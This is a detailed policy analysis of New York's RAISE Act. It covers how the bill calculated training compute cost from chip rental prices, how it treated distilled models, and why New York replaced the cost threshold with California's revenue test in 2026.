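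Other accounts contain similar mistakes. WRVO (2025), a public radio station, reported four days after the vote that safety protocols would be subject to third-party review. TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025) named S. 6953A as the version that passed. It also listed S. 6953 among the bills that had run out of time, although both numbers refer to the same bill. The State Senate's website has carried the A print, which may explain some of the confusion.

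Two other law firms described the definitions more accurately. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in aggregate, with no separate $5 million condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) correctly connected the $5 million to distillation, but wrote "at least" $5 million where the bill required more than $5 million.

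## How is the cost of a training run worked out, and when does it matter?

The version of the RAISE Act that passed, the New York State Senate's B print, based the compute cost of a model's final training run on the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training started, as "reasonably assessed" by whoever did the training. At late 2026 prices, 10^26 operations would cost between about $96 million and $294 million on commonly rented NVIDIA chips. Most of that range is above the $100 million cost threshold, so the operation count usually decides whether the definition covers a model. The cost test matters when rental prices are low, the developer trains with lower-precision numbers, or the chips are very new.

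### What the definition counts

For a company that owns its chips, the rental price is usually well above the real cost of a training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the real cost by adding the electricity bill to the value the hardware lost during training, at about 28 percent a year. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average. A run that really cost its owner $60 million could therefore have a compute cost of around $120 million at cloud prices and meet the cost threshold. The purchase price of the hardware can overstate the real cost by much more. The paper estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that training the model used up only $40 million in hardware value and energy.

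The bill used published American prices wherever the chips were, so private discounts and local electricity prices or rents did not affect the calculated cost of a training run.

The start date mattered much more. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rent for an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026. A run of 35 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) would have had a compute cost of $94 million if it started in early August and $115 million if it started in early September. Fixing the price at the start let a company know its rate before committing to a run, but also meant that a few weeks' delay could decide whether the law covered the model.

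The prices only had to be "published", and customers cannot always get a published price. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026. The firm's index for the chip was still about $2.80 in February and March.

Some chips have no published price. According to the cloud company Spheron, no cloud provider had listed an hourly rate for NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, by October 2026. A company that designs its own chips and never rents them out would have the same problem. It would have to estimate a price from comparable hardware, and the bill gave no method for doing so.

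### What "final training run" leaves out

The final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the computing behind a model, including experiments and failed attempts, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. A model with a $90 million final run could have needed $108 million to $360 million of computing in total and still fall below the bill's cost threshold. The bill also left out salaries and shares for research staff, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of the four models they studied in detail.

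The bill did not define "final training run", so it is unclear which stages count toward the cost when a model is trained in several. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include the main stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is the sensible reading, since otherwise a developer could count only the last and cheapest stage. But the bill did not limit its operation count to the final run. It covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that some early work counted toward the operations but not the cost.

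The definition was generous to developers, who made the assessment themselves and could leave out most of their research spending. It was less clear than Zvi Mowshowitz suggested when he called it "as clear and generous as one could hope", because "average" could mean several different prices for the same chip on the same day.

### The formula

Someone who knows only the operation count can estimate the cost with the formula that Denain and Wu use:

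**Compute cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Peak operations per second is the manufacturer's top speed for the chip. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into training the model. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour.

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 binary digits. That speed relies on a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the numbers and which developers rarely use in training. Without it the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. At 40 percent utilization, the figure that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes, the calculation for 10^26 operations is:

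1. 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 useful operations per chip-hour.
2. 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) = about 70 million chip-hours.
3. 70 million × $2 = about $140 million.

The break-even price is $100 million divided by 70 million chip-hours, or about $1.42 per chip-hour. Above that price, any model trained this way with more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test excludes none of them. Below it, some models exceed 10^26 operations without costing more than $100 million.

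Utilization has a large effect on cost. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 25 percent, the same run would take 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million at $2 an hour. A developer that uses its chips less efficiently therefore has a higher compute cost for the same number of operations.

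Reinforcement learning also raises the cost per operation, because the model has to generate many answers to learn from and chips do this less efficiently. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the main stage at 40 percent utilization and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning at 10 percent. Each stage takes about 56 million chip-hours, so reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the operations but half the cost. At $2 an hour, the whole run costs about $225 million. As developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes more likely to pass the cost test.

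### Less precise numbers and newer chips

Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the H100 can process twice as fast. The operation count stays the same because the bill counted every operation equally, whatever its precision. The run needs half as many chip-hours, about 35 million, which cost $70 million at $2 an hour. The break-even price doubles to $2.85 an hour.

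That is very close to actual rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from specialist AI cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53. An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations would have cost $96 million at the lower price and $124 million at the higher one.

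The B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, can perform 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 4,500 trillion in 8-bit, based on NVIDIA's figures without sparsity. But it costs more to rent. 정 gives a price of $6.75 an hour for September 2026, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November. The November price is "implied", so it may not count as a published one.

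The table applies 40 percent utilization to a run of 10^26 operations.

| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours | Break-even price | Price in late 2026 | Compute cost | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $1.42 | $2.74 to $3.53 | $192 million to $248 million | Operation count |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.85 | $2.74 to $3.53 | $96 million to $124 million | Depends on the price source |
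| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 | $6.75 to $9.52 | $208 million to $294 million | Operation count |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 | $6.75 to $9.52 | $104 million to $147 million | Operation count, narrowly at the lower price |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 million | $25.20 | None published | Unknown | Cost test, if the price is below $25.20 |

The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's preliminary speed of 17,500 trillion operations per second. At a hypothetical price of $15 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost $60 million, and a model would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to pass the cost test. Critics of California's cost test predicted this loosening, but it depends on developers keeping such a fast chip busy. At 20 percent utilization, the break-even price would be $12.60, not far above the $10.85 that EconoTimes gives for the B300, a slightly newer version of the B200.

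### How the answer has moved since 2024

At index prices in early 2024, the operation count determined whether a model was covered in nearly every case. Chip rental prices then fell by about half in two years, and a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could have trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. In the second half of 2026, prices became erratic and rose sharply for newer chips.

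| Date | H100 price per hour | Source | 10^26 operations, 16-bit | 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $5.78 | SemiAnalysis | $406 million | $203 million |
| Late 2024 | $3.91 | SemiAnalysis | $275 million | $137 million |
| Spring 2025 | $3.34 | SemiAnalysis | $235 million | $117 million |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | SemiAnalysis | $199 million | $99.7 million |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | SemiAnalysis | $197 million | $98 million |
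| September 2026 | $3.28 | 정 | $230 million | $115 million |
| October 2026, completed rentals | $2.74 | EconoTimes | $192 million | $96 million |
| October 2026, advertised | $3.53 | EconoTimes | $248 million | $124 million |

The sources measure prices differently, so the later rows do not exactly continue the earlier series. The SemiAnalysis index gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, which tend to charge more. The firm also lists much lower prices for longer contracts, at $2.50 to $3.10 in early 2024 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. At those October prices, a 16-bit run would have cost $102 million to $137 million, and an 8-bit run $51 million to $68 million. If "average published market prices" included long contracts, the cost test would have excluded many more models.

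The B200 shows the reversal more clearly. SemiAnalysis listed it at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. At that price, an 8-bit run would cost $57 million, well below the cost threshold. At the September price that 정 reported, the same run would cost $104 million.

Demand for chips had outgrown supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents, pointed to the popularity of Anthropic's Claude models and open models, and to newly funded AI companies that needed chips. The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks, although the B200 price reported by EconoTimes was still rising in late November.

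The price of renting chips can rise for months at a time, so a model's legal status could change in either direction even if the technology stayed the same. People on both sides of the argument over California's SB 1047 assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, and over several years they may still be right, because each new chip performs many more operations per hour.

### What large training runs have cost

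The largest companies' runs are far enough above $100 million that none of these details would change the result. The research group Epoch AI estimated the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of an H100:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
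| Compute cost, multiplying these figures | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that each low figure has only a one-in-ten chance of being too high, so all three are unlikely to be right at once. Even if they were, the run would have cost more than $100 million.

Cottier and colleagues found that the owner's cost of training the biggest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected a run of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses more recent estimates from Epoch AI's database and finds roughly tenfold growth between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, compared with about eighteenfold under the earlier trend. Growth in spending on single runs may have slowed, or outsiders may lack the information to estimate the most expensive recent ones. Tenfold growth from GPT-4's $40 million gives a cost of about $400 million, which could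 double if the run is valued at cloud prices.

Final runs are still a small share of what these companies spend on computing. Denain and Wu compared them with all the computing that three companies used for research and development:

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
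| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Each spent well over $100 million on research computing in a year, but by these shares each company's final runs came to about $30 million in total, divided among several models. The words "final training run" therefore made a large difference to companies of this size, because a test based on all research computing would have put them above $100 million.

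The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the company's share would be about 12 percent.

Denain and Wu also point out that a company that learns from its rivals' results can skip much of the experimentation. A pioneer might spend $1 billion to find a method that works, and an imitator $200 million to repeat it. If their final training runs were the same, both would have had the same compute cost under the bill. That is reasonable for a law concerned with what the finished model can do.

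The $100 million threshold is small beside the leading companies' budgets. In a breakdown of 2025 finances, Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $110 million a day, though that total includes the cost of serving customers as well as training.

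### Checking a company's figure

A regulator with access to a developer's records would not need most of the formula. The developer knows how many chip-hours it used, so the compute cost is simply chip-hours multiplied by price. To dispute a figure, the attorney general would have needed:

- usage logs or cloud invoices showing the type of chip and the hours it ran
- evidence of which jobs belonged to the final run and which were experiments
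- the date on which training started
- the prices the developer used, and its reasons for choosing them.

The bill did not require anyone to keep records of chip-hours or prices. Large developers had to keep a safety protocol and test records, but these would not show either figure, and a company that judged itself to be below the thresholds did not have to keep them. The state would have had to suspect a company first and then obtain its logs through an investigation or a lawsuit.

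Outsiders can find some reason to suspect that a training run exceeded a cost threshold. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, to help estimate how many chips trained GPT-4.5. But its estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run leave a more than fourfold range in chip-hours, even before anyone chooses a price per chip-hour. Such an estimate can identify a very large run, but it is far too imprecise to show whether a model near $100 million falls above or below that line.

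Estimating from the operation count has the same weakness. By NVIDIA's figures, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion for the H800, a related chip with the same 16-bit speed. At $2.74 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations cost $96 million with NVIDIA's figure and $126 million with Denain and Wu's.

Even people with full access to the logs could disagree about which price to apply. Suppose a company started a run in mid-October 2026 and used 36 million H100 chip-hours, enough for slightly more than 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals, the model would have cost $99 million and fallen outside the definition. At the advertised price of $3.53, it would have cost $127 million and met the definition.

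The attorney general could argue that advertised rates are the clearest example of "published market prices". The company could reply that an index of completed rentals is also published and better reflects the market. Because the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment, the state would probably have had to show that the company's choice was unreasonable, not just that another price was better. A company near the threshold therefore had good reason to pick the lowest price it could defend.

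Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute by naming a price benchmark in the statute. A candidate appeared on 1 December 2026, about eight months after New York dropped the cost test. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, has started publishing 16 daily assessments of US computing prices. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, each rented either on demand or at a cheaper rate that lets the provider interrupt service, with prices both by the hour and by the amount of text a model produces. A statute would still have to specify the type of rental and include a rule for chips not on the list, such as Rubin. 吳 also notes that cloud companies, their customers and traders still need to accept the benchmark.

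## Which distilled models did New York's bill cover?

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train and had learned from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The 2026 amendment dropped this rule, which would mostly have added models from companies that the bill already regulated. A startup that distilled a single model would have had no duties under the bill. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models prompted the rule, would probably have had none either.

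### How a small model escapes an operation count

Engineers call the larger model in distillation the teacher and the smaller one the student. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with two trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, this takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The developer then has the teacher write five trillion tokens of worked answers and trains a student with 50 billion weights to reproduce them. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations, 1/160 as many. On H100 chips at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, that training costs about $2.9 million.

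A count of the student's training operations includes none of the teacher's training run. Even including the operations the teacher used to write the answers, the student's total would still be only about a fifth of 10^26, because producing text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2 × 10^25 in this example.

### DeepSeek and the sponsors

DeepSeek made distillation a political issue in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. The company had said that V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

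Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act less than two months after the release. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post published the same day, called the bill's coverage of distilled models the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of California's SB 1047. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that California's 2025 law, SB 53, has no distillation rule.

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He did not want a law that applied only to the first companies to reach the frontier while others, especially overseas, introduced similar risks. When Labenz asked what the bill would lose without the clause, Bores said it would not cover anything like DeepSeek. He was explaining his own thinking, so this doesn't establish what Gounardes intended.

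Bores also accepted that the bill would not cover DeepSeek's first models. He believed that V3 was distilled from OpenAI's o1, and that o1 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so V3 was not distilled from a qualifying model. He gave no evidence for either belief.

Even with a qualifying teacher, DeepSeek would have been exempt because of its low spending, which was a large part of why it alarmed people. If it had distilled a 10^26-operation model for $6 million, it would have produced a frontier model but still had no duties under the bill, because one $6 million model fell far short of the $100 million aggregate test.

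### What counted as distillation

The New York State Senate's B print defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

In supervised learning, a developer gives a model examples with the right answers and adjusts it to reproduce them. Training a student model on a teacher model's written answers is one example. Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony that Google researchers first developed knowledge distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that a common use today is to create synthetic training data. Because the bill mentioned a larger model's "output", it also covered this newer use, even by a company with access only to the text a rival's model produces and not to its weights.

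The definition did not cover a student model trained only by reinforcement learning, even if a larger model scored its answers. In that case, the student learns from the larger model's scores without copying its answers. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with supervised training on a larger model's answers. A developer that did so would have had a much weaker argument that its model was outside the definition, since the supervised stage alone could count as distillation.

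The bill set no minimum for how much of the student's training had to come from the teacher, and its definition of distillation did not require intent. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so a developer that collects web pages will train on some of it without meaning to. A court would probably not have counted this as distillation, but the bill did not clearly distinguish distillation from ordinary training on web data.

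The bill's definition of distillation required the student model to be smaller than its teacher. A student of the same size or larger was excluded, however closely it matched the teacher. It could still count as a frontier model under the main definition, but only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

The bill also didn't define size. The number of weights is the natural measure, but many recent models use only some of their weights on each token. A student that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion weights on each token is larger than a teacher that uses all of its 400 billion if size means total weights, but much smaller if it means weights used per token.

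The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" excluded specialized student models. A model that learned only to summarize contracts would not have matched a general-purpose teacher, and Bores described the clause as covering students with performance as broad as the original's. But the same reading would exclude a student that kept the teacher's knowledge of biology and little else, even though such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one of the harms the bill was written to prevent.

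For general-purpose student models, the bill set no benchmark or acceptable gap for deciding when a student was "similar" to its teacher. PBS reports that Anthropic describes distillation as training "a less capable model" on a stronger one's outputs. A weak model can improve greatly this way and still fall well short of its teacher.

### Which teachers counted

The teacher model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds in the main definition. This excluded models distilled from small models and had three other effects.

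First, the cost test for teachers also affected which students the bill covered. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million was not a frontier model, so a student distilled from it for $20 million was not one either. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have stopped covering some teachers and all of their students.

Second, the rule covered only one generation of distillation. The bill required the teacher to meet the main definition, so a distilled model could be a frontier model but not a qualifying teacher. If a company distilled a large model into a medium one, and then the medium one into a small one, the rule would have covered only the medium one. The state could have argued that the small model had also learned indirectly from the large model's output, but the text does not clearly support this.

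Third, a company often cannot tell whether its teacher model qualifies. If it learns from a rival's model over the internet, it may not know that model's size, operation count or cost. The bill let developers assess the compute cost of models they had trained themselves, but gave no method for assessing other developers' models.

These conditions also make it harder to name covered models than some summaries suggest. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of smaller, cheaper models made by distillation. But each would have been covered only if its teacher model exceeded both thresholds, its capabilities were similar to the teacher's, and its training cost more than $5 million.

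### What $5 million buys

At the same chip price and utilization as before, $5 million pays for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or one thirty-eighth of 10^26. The 50-billion-weight student would reach that figure after about 8.7 trillion tokens. That much computation is enough to train a medium-sized model from scratch, and far more than a company needs to adapt an existing one.

As an example of how cheap adaptation can be, Labenz cited a project he had contributed to, which fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25. The model became malicious in areas well beyond coding. The project changed the model's behavior but did not transfer abilities from a larger model, so it is evidence about the price of adaptation, not about distillation.

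Better evidence on distillation emerged in 2026. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, states that Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. PBS reports that in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other labs of such campaigns, and OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models. The figures count accounts and exchanges, so they show the scale of the copying but not how much ability the student models gained.

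They do allow a rough estimate of training cost. Suppose each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and one company trained an existing model with 50 billion weights on all 16 million of them. Training on those 32 billion tokens would take about 10^22 operations and cost roughly $18,000. The company would have to do about 270 times as much training to reach $5 million.

Whether such a model passed the $5 million threshold would therefore have depended on what else counted:

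- **The student's earlier training.** If the company had built the student itself for $20 million and then spent $18,000 on distillation, the compute cost "for such model" was probably the whole $20 million. If it had started from someone else's free model, its own cost was $18,000. Labenz asked whether he could distill DeepSeek's R1 into one of Meta's Llama models as long as he stayed under the spending limits, and Bores said yes, which suggests that only a developer's own spending counted.
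- **The teacher's work.** In the opening example, writing five trillion tokens would cost about $38 million at the same chip price and efficiency, against $2.9 million for training the student. The bill counted only compute used in the "final training run". A developer that generated the answers beforehand could reasonably leave that cost out. A developer that ran the teacher alongside the student during training would have found it harder to do so.

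The threshold was thus least likely to cover the cheapest kind of copying, in which a company improves a capable open model by training it on a rival model's answers. This gap matters if the copies are themselves dangerous. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that a distilled model may inherit a frontier model's capabilities but lose its safety guardrails, in which case the teacher's safety plan gives little assurance that the student is safe.

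The bill's incident-reporting rule could also have applied to large-scale copying. Its list of safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Collecting a model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts would plausibly have counted as unauthorized use. The teacher's developer might then have had to tell the state within 72 hours, even if the student cost too little to train for the bill to cover it.

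### The aggregate test

A frontier model had no legal consequences unless a large developer had trained it, and the aggregate test decided which developers were large.

A company that had trained even one ordinary frontier model automatically met the aggregate test, because such a model had to have a compute cost above $100 million. The test could therefore exclude only a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

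| Case | Original print, March 2025 | Passed bill, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A lab distills its own ordinary frontier model into a student for $1 million | Student covered | Student not covered |
| A startup spends $6 million on one student of a qualifying teacher | A frontier model, but the startup is not a large developer | Same |
| A firm spends $120 million on twenty such students | Firm and all twenty models covered | Same |
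| A company spends $50 million on a student of a teacher trained with 9 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

The lab in the first row was already a large developer because of its teacher model. The New York State Senate's original print required it to prepare a safety protocol, test the $1 million student model and keep records before releasing the student. The B print removed those duties for the student but not for the teacher.

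The teacher's own protocol would not necessarily have covered cheap student models either. The original print required the lab to describe how it would test whether the teacher could be used to create another "foundation model" that posed a critical risk. The A print and later versions replaced "foundation model" with "frontier model", and a $1 million student was not a frontier model under the B print. The lab still had to consider whether someone could misuse or modify the teacher, but the bill no longer specifically required it to consider cheap students.

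The firm in the third row would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model, when its total reached $102 million. Bores gave a similar example of a company with twenty distilled models at $5 million each. That company would not have qualified, because the bill required more than $5 million per model and more than $100 million in total, and his figures exactly equal those limits.

A firm could not easily have avoided the test by splitting its models among several companies, because the bill defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert. A buyer could also become a large developer without training a model if it acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model and the seller kept none.

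Very few companies would spend $100 million on distilled models without ever training an ordinary frontier model, so the rule mainly brought more models under the law, and hardly any more companies. It typically covered a medium-sized student model, costing more than $5 million, from a lab that already had to follow the law for the teacher model.

### Would a startup have been regulated?

In *New York's RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm BurgherGray, Eden calls the distillation rule a trap for startups. For example, Eden claims that a company with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation would have to write safety protocols, review them every year and report incidents, and that a $1 million fine could threaten its survival.

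This is wrong under the bill that passed. The company spent a twentieth of what the aggregate test required, and putting all its capital into distillation would have brought it to less than a third of that amount. Its model would not have been a frontier model either, because it cost exactly $5 million. The original print had the same aggregate test, so it would also have exempted the company.

The claim also conflicts with the alert's own description of a large developer as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, because Eden applies a large developer's duties to a startup "nowhere near" that figure. The mistake seems to come from combining two versions of the law. The revenue figure and the $1 million fine match the 2026 version, while the distillation rule comes from the 2025 one.

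The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers, made a more plausible argument in a letter to legislative leaders two days before the vote. It warned that leading developers might stop releasing open models in New York, partly because of duties on AI "derived from frontier models", and that startups would lose access to models they depended on. Startups could be harmed in this way even if the bill regulated none of them. The Alliance gave no evidence of how likely developers were to withdraw, and the new $5 million threshold had just removed the cheapest distilled models from the bill.

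The same letter objected that the operation count was a poor measure of risk because efficient, smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. That criticism is fair, and it is also the best reason for a distillation rule, which can cover smaller models that the count alone would miss.

Eden's argument about foreign developers is stronger. Bores said the bill would apply to a model made available in New York through an app store. But if the developer had no presence in the United States, the attorney general would have had no practical way to obtain its records or collect a fine. To regulate a model from a future DeepSeek, the state would have needed to prove which model it was distilled from, how much its training cost and how closely it matched that model, probably without the company's cooperation.

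## Why did New York replace the cost test with a revenue test?

Governor Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only if the legislature rewrote it based on California's SB 53, which already sorted developers by revenue. New York adopted the revenue test along with the rest of California's text. The bill's sponsors wanted to keep compute cost as the measure and lost, although they won back some of the stricter duties.

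### California's text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, more than three months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Both states now use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A California Assembly committee had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025. Illinois later adopted the same thresholds as New York and California.

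In the second week of December, Hochul sent New York lawmakers a draft that crossed out their entire bill. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky cited two people who had seen the draft as saying its new text came from SB 53 with minimal changes. Bloomberg Government reporters who viewed the proposed changes themselves confirmed the resemblance in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

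| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as the draft |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No rule | No rule |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
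| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, had wanted a stronger law than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that lawmakers received the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A veto looked likely unless Hochul changed her position, it reports, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. Weeks earlier, insiders had thought an outright veto unlikely, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

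### Pressure on the governor

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, had asked Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York during 2025, Lapowsky reports. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

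Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. The week she sent her draft, the political fund Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Its backers included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said their "gut reaction" was that the fund had scared the governor. Bores also blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

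Lobbying probably played a part, since Hochul proposed what the companies had asked for. But supporters of the bill had money too. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and sources suggested to The American Prospect that she had let the bill wait on her desk to get as much as possible from both sides. The draft also went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's.

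Federal politics also favored using SB 53's text. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the bill, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. A governor who wanted to defy the order at the lowest risk had a reason to choose that text, since the largest companies were already preparing to follow it.

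### The bargain

Lawmakers won several concessions from Hochul before her deadline. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had happened. Hochul's draft had allowed 15 days and required a report only if an incident had definitely taken place. Developers would also have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas the draft had required them to describe how they *approach* risks. The state would set up a new oversight office, which California's law does not provide for.

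The final law dropped the compute-cost measure and the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Gounardes still called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it showed that SB 53 was a first step and "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes had a good case on reporting deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but New York had adopted California's rule for who had to comply.

In a memo accompanying her signature, Hochul complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wrote that the agreed changes would add incident reports within 72 hours and, to promote transparency, safety frameworks with standardized criteria. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the memo also dealt with incident reports about modified frontier models.

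None of these passages gives a reason for replacing compute cost with revenue. The governor's complaint about specificity fits the June bill's duties better than its thresholds. The bill barred "unreasonable" risks without defining the term, while the 2026 law lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. The June thresholds were precise numbers, but the developer had to make its own reasonable assessment of compute cost, and a governor worried about vagueness could fairly have objected to that.

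### From the deal to the final text

Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly as A 9449, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). The Senate passed the matching bill, S. 8828, by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January. The Assembly replaced its own version with the Senate's, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

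The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the cost test and the distillation rule were therefore in force for about a week.

In July 2026, four months after New York repealed its $100 million cost test, the law firm Skadden still attributed the test to the state in a legal summary.

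### Who is a frontier developer?

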